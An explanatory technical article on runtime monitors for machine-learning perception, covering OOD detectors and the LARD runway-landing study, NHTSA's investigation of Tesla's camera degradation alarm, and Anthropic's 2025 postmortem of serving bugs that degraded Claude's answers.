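Other detectors measure distance. Just before its last layer, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers *h*, its features. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of the training images in each class, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary, alone and together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is:

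d² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image 4 units from the class average in the first feature has a distance of 4, but one 4 units away in the second has a distance of only 1, because that feature often varies that much. The detector rejects images beyond a chosen distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists 20 scores based on a network's outputs or features, including these two.

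A box monitor records the range of each neuron's activation during training and raises an alarm if any activation later falls outside its range. A single box can accept combinations of activations unlike any seen in training. Suppose two neurons had training activations of (1, 1), (2, 2), (8, 8) and (9, 9). One box covering 1 to 9 for each neuron would accept (2, 8), which is far from all four points. If engineers first group the points into two clusters and draw a box around each, the monitor rejects (2, 8).

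*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a related monitor that stores activation patterns and compares new ones with them by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. If 1 means an active neuron and 0 an inactive one, the patterns 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2. This kind of monitor checks only whether the combination of active neurons resembles a stored one, not how strongly each neuron responds.

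### Disagreement among several networks

Engineers can also train several networks for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Such a group is called an ensemble. Its total uncertainty has two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Entropy is zero when a prediction is certain and, with two classes, reaches one bit when the prediction is 50/50. If one network is certain that a strip is a runway and another is certain that it is a taxiway, their average is 50/50, so the total entropy is one bit, all of it from disagreement. If both networks predict 50/50, the total is again one bit, but none of it comes from disagreement, and the image may be too blurred for anyone to tell.

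Rahman and colleagues report that ensembles have repeatedly been found to estimate uncertainty well. Ensembles resemble N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a voter compares the results. Unlike identical copies of a program, versions from separate teams should contain different mistakes.

Comparing the outputs of several networks exposes more errors when the networks' mistakes are more independent. Suppose each of three networks misreads 300 of 10,000 images. If the errors were independent, all three would misread the same image only 10,000 × 0.03³ = 0.27 times on average, and disagreement would expose nearly every error. But if 200 of the 300 errors came from a shared gap in the training data, such as a lack of runways beside parallel taxiways, and all three networks made the same mistake on those images, disagreement could catch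 at most 100 of each network's 300 errors. This limit would remain even with a hundred networks that shared the gap.

Teams in N-version programming can also make the same mistake, for example by misunderstanding the same ambiguous requirement. But for learned components, the training data largely serves as the specification, and every network in an ensemble usually gets the same data. Using different random initial weights varies how the networks fit the data but does not fill gaps in it. Networks trained on data from different sources or sensors would be more like separate teams.

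More training data of the same kind can even make disagreement between networks less useful for spotting unusual inputs. Li and colleagues point out that more data narrows the range of plausible networks, so the networks' predictions converge, including on images unlike any in training. In their test with a Bayesian last layer, which stands in for many slightly different networks, detection got worse as they added training data.

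### A monitor trained on degraded images

A monitor can also learn from examples of bad conditions. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built one for a network that reads German speed limit signs. They took 4,110 images and added haze and blur at five levels each, which gave 25 datasets. For haze, they mixed each pixel *x* with a fog colour *C*:

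x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

With ε = 0.4 and a fog brightness of 200, pixels of brightness 50 and 150 become 110 and 170, so the contrast between them falls from 100 to 60. The blur transformation replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

The sign reader's accuracy was at least 70% on 15 datasets, labelled "normal operation"; between 40% and 70% on seven, labelled "limited speed"; and below 40% on three, labelled "stop or hand over to a person". A second network, trained to predict the label from the image, was right 92% of the time.

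This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that always output "normal" would be right 60% of the time. Vardal and colleagues also split the images at random after degrading them, so the test set contained signs from the training set with slightly more or less haze. The result therefore doesn't show how well the monitor would do on new signs or in real fog. The labels describe average accuracy under given conditions. If the sign reader misreads a perfectly clear image, the correct label is still "normal", so the monitor isn't designed to catch that error. The method's advantage is that engineers decide in advance how the vehicle should respond to each label.

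### Safety gained and availability lost

A monitor that rejects every image lets no errors through. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) mentions this extreme case, in which the system is safe but performs badly. A useful evaluation therefore has to count both the errors a monitor catches and the correct answers it discards.

Suppose a network misreads 300 of 10,000 images, and a monitor rejects 600 images, of which 180 are misread:

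| | Misread | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Accepted | 120 | 9,280 | 9,400 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The error rate among accepted images falls from 3% to 1.28% (120 of 9,400). The monitor also rejects 420 of the 9,700 correct readings, or 4.3%. Rejecting 600 images at random would have caught only about 18 errors and left the error rate at 3%.

A stricter threshold catches more errors, but each one costs more. For the same hypothetical monitor, the trade-off might look like this:

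| Images rejected | Misread images caught | Error rate among accepted | Correct readings lost | Extra correct readings lost per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 2.04% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 600 | 180 | 1.28% | 4.3% | 4 |
| 1,500 | 240 | 0.71% | 13.0% | 14 |
| 4,000 | 285 | 0.25% | 38.3% | 55 |

The network often misreads the most suspicious images, so the early rejections discard relatively few correct readings. Later rejections discard mostly correct readings. An operator who considers a misread image 20 times as harmful as a needless rejection should reject as many as 1,500 images, but not 4,000.

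Dario and colleagues use three measures for this trade-off. Safety gain is the share of images misread and rejected, residual hazard is the share misread but accepted, and availability cost is the share read correctly but rejected. With 600 rejections, these are 1.8%, 1.2% and 4.2%. All three are shares of all images, so a safety gain of 1.8% is good if the network misreads 3% of images but poor if it misreads 20%.

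### The landing study

LARD's training images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues removed those outside their design domain and used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They kept all images of a runway in the same set because these images are so alike that a random split would have overstated the network's performance. The network was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector that draws a box around the runway.

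They scored each box the network drew by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. The usual minimum is 0.5, but they required 0.7 because landing needs precision. A box of the right size that is too far to one side by 20% of its width scores 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 and counts as wrong. They counted an image as misread if the network missed the runway or drew a wrong box.

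Three monitors ran in sequence. The flight-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the design domain, but not the weather, which LARD doesn't record. The image-statistics monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the number of edges, and rejected an image if any of the four was in the extreme tail of the training distribution, such as the outer 1%. The activation monitor was a box monitor, fitted only to training images in which the network had found the runway correctly.

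The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network misread 20.2% of them. (It also found 78.1% of the runways, which doesn't quite fit, since each image contained one runway and at least 21.9% should therefore count as misread.) The last column of the table follows from the other figures:

| Monitors | Misread and rejected | Misread and accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted |
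|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Flight conditions and image statistics | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Flight conditions and activations | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image statistics and activations | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
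| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together rejected about half of the misread images. They also report that the combined gain was nearly the sum of the individual gains, which they take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the monitors rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would catch 41% of the errors, compared with the 48% that the monitors caught. The error rate among accepted images was still 17.7%.

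Only the activation monitor was much better than chance at identifying misread images. About 38% of the images it rejected were misread, nearly twice the overall rate, compared with 22% for the flight-conditions monitor and 21% for the image-statistics monitor. Adding the image-statistics monitor to the other two discarded correct readings for another 10.8% of images and left the error rate among accepted images practically unchanged.

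These results slightly understate how well the flight-conditions monitor works. An aircraft too far to one side shouldn't rely on this system to land, even if the network's output is correct, so a monitor that checks flight conditions should reject that input. Still, leaving the approach cone was a poor predictor of the network's errors in this study. The image-statistics monitor was also deliberately simple, and a more sophisticated one might perform better.

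### Blur, fog and noise

In a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images in five ways, each at three levels. The aircraft's recorded position did not change, so the flight-conditions monitor could not detect the corruption, and they tested only the other two. Each cell below gives rounded percentages of all images for light, medium and severe corruption:

| Corruption | Misread without a monitor | Image statistics: errors caught | Image statistics: correct readings lost | Activations: errors caught | Activations: correct readings lost |
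|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28 / 45 / 61 | 24 / 45 / 61 | 57 / 54 / 40 | 7 / 13 / 20 | 9 / 9 / 10 |
| Defocus blur | 25 / 42 / 62 | 7 / 42 / 62 | 27 / 58 / 38 | 6 / 9 / 13 | 8 / 12 / 15 |
| Fog | 24 / 26 / 29 | 9 / 20 / 28 | 31 / 59 / 67 | 5 / 6 / 8 | 8 / 9 / 9 |
| Frosted blur | 27 / 39 / 41 | 5 / 6 / 28 | 14 / 13 / 43 | 5 / 6 / 8 | 9 / 11 / 10 |
| Gaussian noise | 32 / 60 / 82 | 32 / 60 / 82 | 68 / 40 / 18 | 4 / 4 / 5 | 11 / 15 / 9 |

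The image-statistics monitor missed no errors at any noise level because it rejected nearly every noisy image, including the 68% that the network read correctly under light noise. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are rare. That is reasonable for severe noise, where the network was wrong 82% of the time. It is harder to defend for medium fog, where the monitor rejected 79% of the images although the network read 74% of them correctly.

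For light defocus blur, the monitor was slightly worse than no monitor. The network misread 21% of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 25% of all images, so the error rate among accepted images rose to 26%. The monitor measured how unusual an image was, and the most unusual images were not the ones the network was most likely to misread.

The activation monitor did badly on noise. At the severe level, it caught errors in only 5% of the images, although the network misread 82%. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the activations behind each box the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. An ordinary assertion could help. The design domain guarantees one visible runway, so any image in which the network doesn't find exactly one must be outside the domain or misread. Dario and colleagues mention consistency checks of this general kind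 but didn't test one.

### Detecting unusual inputs or detecting errors

The landing results fit the earlier finding by Guérin and colleagues that unusual inputs are a poor stand-in for errors. They built 54 scenarios from two network designs and three sets of ordinary images, combined with images of unfamiliar objects, altered images and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Since they knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

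For unfamiliar objects, the easiest case, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It missed the rest because they occurred on ordinary images. It missed more errors with altered images and attacks, and it rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The 93% depends heavily on how common unusual images are. Suppose a network misreads 700 of 10,000 ordinary images. If the test also includes 10,000 images of unfamiliar objects, all of which the network necessarily gets wrong, a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. If it includes only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%. Most deployed systems should be closer to the second case, so benchmarks with equal numbers of ordinary and unusual images can make detection look far more useful than it would be in practice.

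Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the network's errors or to find unusual images. A box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unusual images. They recommend evaluating every monitor by the errors it catches, which is easy because test images have known answers. This recommendation also affects how to test a monitor before deployment. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to check whether a monitor flags synthetically altered data as out-of-distribution, but a monitor could pass that test by rejecting altered images that the network reads correctly.

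The same reasoning led Guérin and colleagues to a small improvement. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. In one case, the network got 127 of 50,000 images wrong, and these were often outliers that stretched the boxes. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in the proportion of false alarms. Dario and colleagues also left them out when fitting their activation monitor.

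### Thresholds for unknown threats

A good score is useful only with a good threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) showed that finding one is harder than most evaluations suggest. They set thresholds for 24 monitors under nine threats, such as blur, unfamiliar objects and attacks. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the same threat as the test. Having such tuning data is unrealistic, because engineers who knew the threat could have added it to the training data.

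Adding a mixture of other threats to the tuning data did not solve the problem. When the threat was not known in advance, it was better to tune on ordinary images alone, using a measure that balances the share of errors caught against the share of correct answers kept. Tuning for the more common F1 score, which ignores the number of correct answers kept, led to a threshold that rejected every image in 116 of 864 experiments. Choosing the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, another common practice, gave a worse balance than optimising the threshold directly.

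### A deeper objection, and results that do not transfer

Li and colleagues argue that most of these detectors are poor even at finding unusual inputs. A low maximum probability means that the network does not strongly favour any label, and a large Mahalanobis distance means that the features are atypical, but neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the Mahalanobis detector achieved an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Across 14 larger networks, detectors based on confidence accepted more than 60% of unusual images on average when set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

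The objection is weaker if the goal is to catch errors. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, photographs with several objects received low confidence, which counted against the detector because the photographs were ordinary. But a network may well choose the wrong object in such a photograph, so the alarm could be justified. If the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object, the detector has failed whether the goal is to catch errors or to detect unfamiliar inputs.

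Success on one dataset also doesn't reliably carry over to another. Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated ordinary images from a particular set of unusual ones, which improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one network, the features that worked for one set made detection worse on two others. Engineers therefore can't choose the right features unless they know in advance what the unusual inputs will look like.

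The usual remedies have similar limits. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved detection on most benchmarks but not on handwritten digits, and reduced accuracy on altered versions of ordinary images by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the new objects resembled the examples in that class. After training with cups and skyscrapers in the class, the network classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters or mice. Larger networks helped, but even the largest tested could not fully separate ordinary from unusual images by their features.

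This makes it hard to name a best detector. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) reviews 16 methods without comparing their accuracy. It finds that monitors of internal activations reveal more about the causes of errors but often need a lot of computation, and it concludes that no single monitor covers every risk. Li and colleagues found that the maximum softmax probability, one of the oldest and simplest scores, remains highly competitive, and that combining it with feature distances doesn't consistently help. An operator can therefore start with the simple score and adopt a more complex one only if it catches more errors on images from the operator's own system.

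### From one image to a landing

Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. Together, the monitors reject 39% of the images that the network reads correctly. If each of those rejections handed control to the pilot, the pilot would have to land the aircraft much of the time.

Vardal and colleagues suggest that a landing system could wait for several high-risk images before it reacts, just as the taxiing aircraft could wait for a second high position reading. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce them from 39% to about 6%. But consecutive images on an approach look much the same, and low sun or a dirty lens affects all of them, so the real reduction would be smaller.

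## Tesla's camera degradation alarm: a monitor under investigation

Dario and colleagues tested their landing monitors on stored images, where a missed error could not harm anyone. Tesla has had a monitor with a similar purpose on public roads since 2021. Its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone, and the monitor is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades their view of the road and warn the driver. The driver must supervise FSD at all times and take over if it fails. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has been investigating crashes in such conditions since October 2024. It is now mainly examining whether the warning comes too late or not at all.

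### Nine crashes

Tesla's earlier cars combined cameras with radar. When the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

Manufacturers must report crashes to NHTSA if a driver assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four such reports from Tesla. In each case, a car with FSD engaged crashed after entering an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian.

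In March 2026, the agency upgraded this preliminary evaluation (PE24031) to an engineering analysis (EA26002). The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death, and the number of vehicles concerned had grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. The alleged defect had also become more specific, and the investigation now centres on the monitor. In 2024, the agency was investigating whether the car's engineering controls failed to react appropriately to poor visibility, whereas the 2026 analysis concerns the degradation detection system's alleged failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

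NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In a companion document with the same title and date, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated detection system and lists six more incidents to analyse.

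None of this means NHTSA has found a defect in the cars. The upgrade could give the agency a basis for seeking a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, still describes the investigation as active. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no recall over poor visibility and no decision to close the case.

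### Tesla's account

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, one day after it sent NHTSA its report on the fatal crash of November 28, 2023. NHTSA gives both dates but does not claim that the report prompted the update. If the crash did prompt the update, Tesla took seven months to start work on a remedy after the alarm's most serious known failure.

According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the other six would presumably have happened the same way. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

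Tesla also says it has removed one cause of the degradation, glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company described "direct photon-counting", a new way of reading the camera sensor that it said eliminates the problem. This would be better than an alarm, because drivers would not need a warning about glare if the camera could see through it. But it would not obviously help with fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the sensor. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for a technical description of the feature, the test results and a list of the cars that have it. The agency also asked whether the feature would have improved the outcome of each crash. The answers were due on August 12.

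### One set of cameras for driving and for the alarm

When FSD detects no vehicle ahead, the road may be empty or the cameras may be failing to capture a vehicle that is there. The degradation detection system has to tell which is true using images from the same cameras. Strong glare can be easy to recognise because it turns part of the image white. Fog is harder because it hides distant objects first. The contrast of a dark object against fog falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which it drops to 5%. If visibility is 100 m, lane markings 20 m ahead keep about 55% of their contrast, while a car 150 m ahead keeps about 1%. Most of the road surface in the image still looks usable, with no obvious sign that a car is missing.

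A second kind of sensor, such as radar, would make this fault easier to detect, just as GPS can expose a wrong position estimate on the taxiing aircraft. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the test records and internal messages behind it. The title alone doesn't show how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented.

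The driver's eyes are also a second sensor, but they are not fully independent of the cameras, because fog or a low sun can blind both. A driver who is watching the road will at least notice the fog and can slow down before an obstacle appears. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

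### The time budget of an alarm

"Detection delay" is too coarse a measure for an alarm that a person has to act on. NHTSA's July letter asks Tesla for several intervals separately, for each condition and level of severity:

- from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from recognition until the driver gets an alert
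- from the alert until the system disengages

It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before the system disengages, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, so that the first interval never ends.

The distances involved are large. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) towards a stationary vehicle hidden by dust. The times and the braking rate below are assumed values, not measurements from a Tesla:

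| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises the dust and alerts the driver | 1 s | 30 m |
| The driver understands the alert and starts to brake | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| The car brakes at 7 m/s² to a stop | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 7.8 s | 169 m |

The braking distance is v²/2a, or 900/14, which is about 64 m. The car therefore has to be at least 169 m from the obstacle when the dust first obscures the cameras' view. The alarm has to respond to the loss of visibility, even though there will usually be nothing in the way, because the cameras may not detect an obstacle until much later.

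The alert has to come at least 139 m before the obstacle, which the car would reach in 4.6 seconds at constant speed. If it comes later, the car hits the obstacle:

| Alert, in seconds before the car would reach the obstacle | Distance at the alert | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 30 m/s |
| 3 | 90 m | 26 m/s |
| 4 | 120 m | 16 m/s |
| 4.7 | 141 m | no impact |

An alert one second before impact is useless to this driver, who hits the obstacle at full speed without braking. A log would still record that the alarm went off before the crash, so an evaluation of this monitor has to count late alerts as misses.

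A stationary obstacle is the hardest case. If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady 20 m/s, the gap closes at only 10 m/s and the same driver needs about 42 m. The car could also reduce the distance it needs by slowing as soon as visibility drops, as the taxiing aircraft does when its position becomes uncertain. Slowing to 20 m/s cuts the total distance needed for a stationary obstacle from 169 m to 99 m.

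Disengaging too early creates a different problem. If the system disengaged one second after the alert and the driver needed 2.5 seconds to take over, the car would travel 45 m with nobody driving it.

### How quickly drivers take over

The 2.5 seconds assume a driver who is paying attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives some measured times from crashes with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance system. In 109 crashes where a Tesla hit something in its path, the agency could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

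| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, more than the 4.6 seconds in the example. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. In any crash where both were true, the driver went more than four seconds without braking. Raising the reaction time from 2.5 seconds to four increases the distance budget from 169 m to 214 m.

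NHTSA measured how long a hazard was visible, not how long drivers took to respond to an alert, so these are not takeover times in the usual sense. The sample also contains only crashes, which leaves out drivers who took over in time, so the figures exaggerate how slow drivers are on average. They do show that some drivers are far too slow, and an alarm has to work for them too. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests of driver reaction times with FSD.

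An alarm also has to get the attention of a driver who may have stopped watching the road. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings had not kept drivers sufficiently engaged, even though the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for attention. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls. The evidence since then is weaker. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* cites an NBC News count of 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, but the count doesn't measure how common this is because it includes only videos that people chose to post.

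Some of Tesla's choices probably make the driver a less reliable fallback. In 2024, the company changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at a phone could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked for the reasons for the change and any safety tests behind it. It also asked Tesla whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla says that drivers must be fully attentive, but a driver who believes Musk's claim has little reason to watch for fog. The release notes for FSD version 15, printed in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe attention monitoring that works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses but is less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles, where the car travels farthest during each second of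 inattention.

### Braking for nothing

Tesla may have had reasons to make its warnings less intrusive, since an alarm that sounded whenever the sun was low would soon lead to alert fatigue. In its letter, NHTSA asks which software changes since April 2023 were meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and how they affected misses. It also asks for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". With those counts, the agency could judge whether Tesla had reduced false alarms but increased misses.

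A separate investigation gives some idea of the consequences of false detections. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers "phantom braking", in which a Tesla suddenly slows with nothing in its way. The agency counted about 25,900 incidents and no crashes. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Part of Tesla's data showed a pattern that matched the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, noting that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

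This suggests that an unnecessary slowdown is usually much less harmful than a missed obstacle, so a car with poor visibility could reasonably slow down before the danger is certain. The comparison is rough because phantom braking was mostly reported in sunny weather, and slowing sharply in fog could be more dangerous, since the driver behind can't see well either.

### Crashes missing from the fleet's records

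Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined, so the nine known crashes may be an undercount. With millions of connected cars, Tesla should otherwise be well placed to find its alarm's misses by checking whether and when the driver got an alert in every crash in poor visibility.

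One gap is that Tesla doesn't automatically receive data on every crash. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives this data only when an airbag or a similar explosive-triggered device deploys. In 2021, airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that American police recorded. The car also needs a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to send the data.

Even the reports that Tesla did file often came late. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash. Most were due one or five days after Tesla learned of the crash. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. One of the late reports concerns a crash in the visibility investigation. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), some data sources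 had not been identifying incidents as intended, and communication faults in the cars may also have played a part. The agency asked how Tesla finds out when these systems stop working. This data pipeline needs its own monitor because a failed feed of crash reports looks the same as a period without crashes.

Missing labels can hide an alarm's misses in particular. NHTSA has not published details of Tesla's labels, but suppose, hypothetically, that 50 crashes happen in glare or fog and the alarm goes off in 10 of them. If engineers find such crashes by searching the logs for degraded-visibility alerts, they will find those 10 but not the other 40. Every crash they examine will have an alert, so the alarm will seem never to miss. If the cars transmit data only when airbags deploy, and that happens in 18% of the crashes, the search will find only about two of the 10. NHTSA's July letter avoids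 this problem by defining the relevant crashes to include those where the car detected poor visibility, a later assessment identified it, or a customer alleged it.

Overall crash rates would not reveal the problem either. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between airbag-deployment crashes with FSD, compared with about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. If 1% of driving took place in poor visibility and crashes there were ten times as frequent as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would rise by only 9%, which is small compared with the more than twofold difference between FSD and manual driving. To measure the alarm's performance, Tesla would have to count crashes and miles in poor visibility separately, using a record of conditions that doesn't depend on the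 alarm, such as weather reports or human review of the video.

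## Claude's degraded answers in 2025: staged release and rollback for a language model service

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got degraded answers for weeks, and the company's tests and canary releases did not reveal why. Canary releases and rollback ought to work well for a company that runs a language model on its own servers, because it handles every request itself and can usually return to an earlier version within about a day. Tesla, by contrast, depends partly on crash reports to learn when its alarm has failed, and some of those reports arrive late or never. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the degraded answers to three faults in the software that serves the models.

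### Three overlapping faults

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software picks from only the most probable tokens, taking enough of them to reach a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. Two of the three faults disrupted this procedure, and the third sent requests to the wrong servers.

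| Fault | Start (2025) | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests go to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | New routing logic from September 4, in place everywhere by September 18 |
| Unlikely tokens get high probabilities | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rollback |
| The most probable token disappears | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

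The routing fault sent some ordinary short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, a context window of one million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.) These requests got worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. At first, the fault affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to these servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

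Routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some of them got a long series of bad answers, while most users noticed nothing.

The second fault came from a misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code the model wrote might contain an obvious syntax error.

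Anthropic seems to have reversed part of this change before it understood the cause. The programmer Willison quotes an earlier notice in which the company attributed 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 to a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs the models. The company had rolled back Opus 4.1 and was doing the same for Opus 4. The dates match those of the corrupted tokens, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days. Engineers can roll back a change without diagnosing the fault, but they may then not know which other models need the same rollback.

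### How a workaround hid the compiler bug

The third fault went further back, to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the software should always take the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround for this case.

In August 2025, the engineers found what looked like the root cause. The models calculate probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converts some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4004 round to the same value in the 16-bit format but remain distinct in 32 bits. If two steps in the calculation produce different results for which token is most probable, that token can drop out of the list of candidates.

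The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed, and this exposed a different bug that the workaround had been hiding without anyone knowing. To save time, the software used an approximate version of top-k, the operation that finds the most probable tokens. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and model configurations.

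Suppose a model is continuing "The capital of France is", and its probabilities are 0.92 for "Paris", 0.04 for "the" and 0.03 for "a". If "Paris" disappears from the candidates, the software will probably pick "the", and the model may carry on with "the city of Paris". That answer is still correct, but in code or a calculation, using the second-best token could ruin the result.

The bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Its behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and 32-bit precision, which are slightly less efficient.

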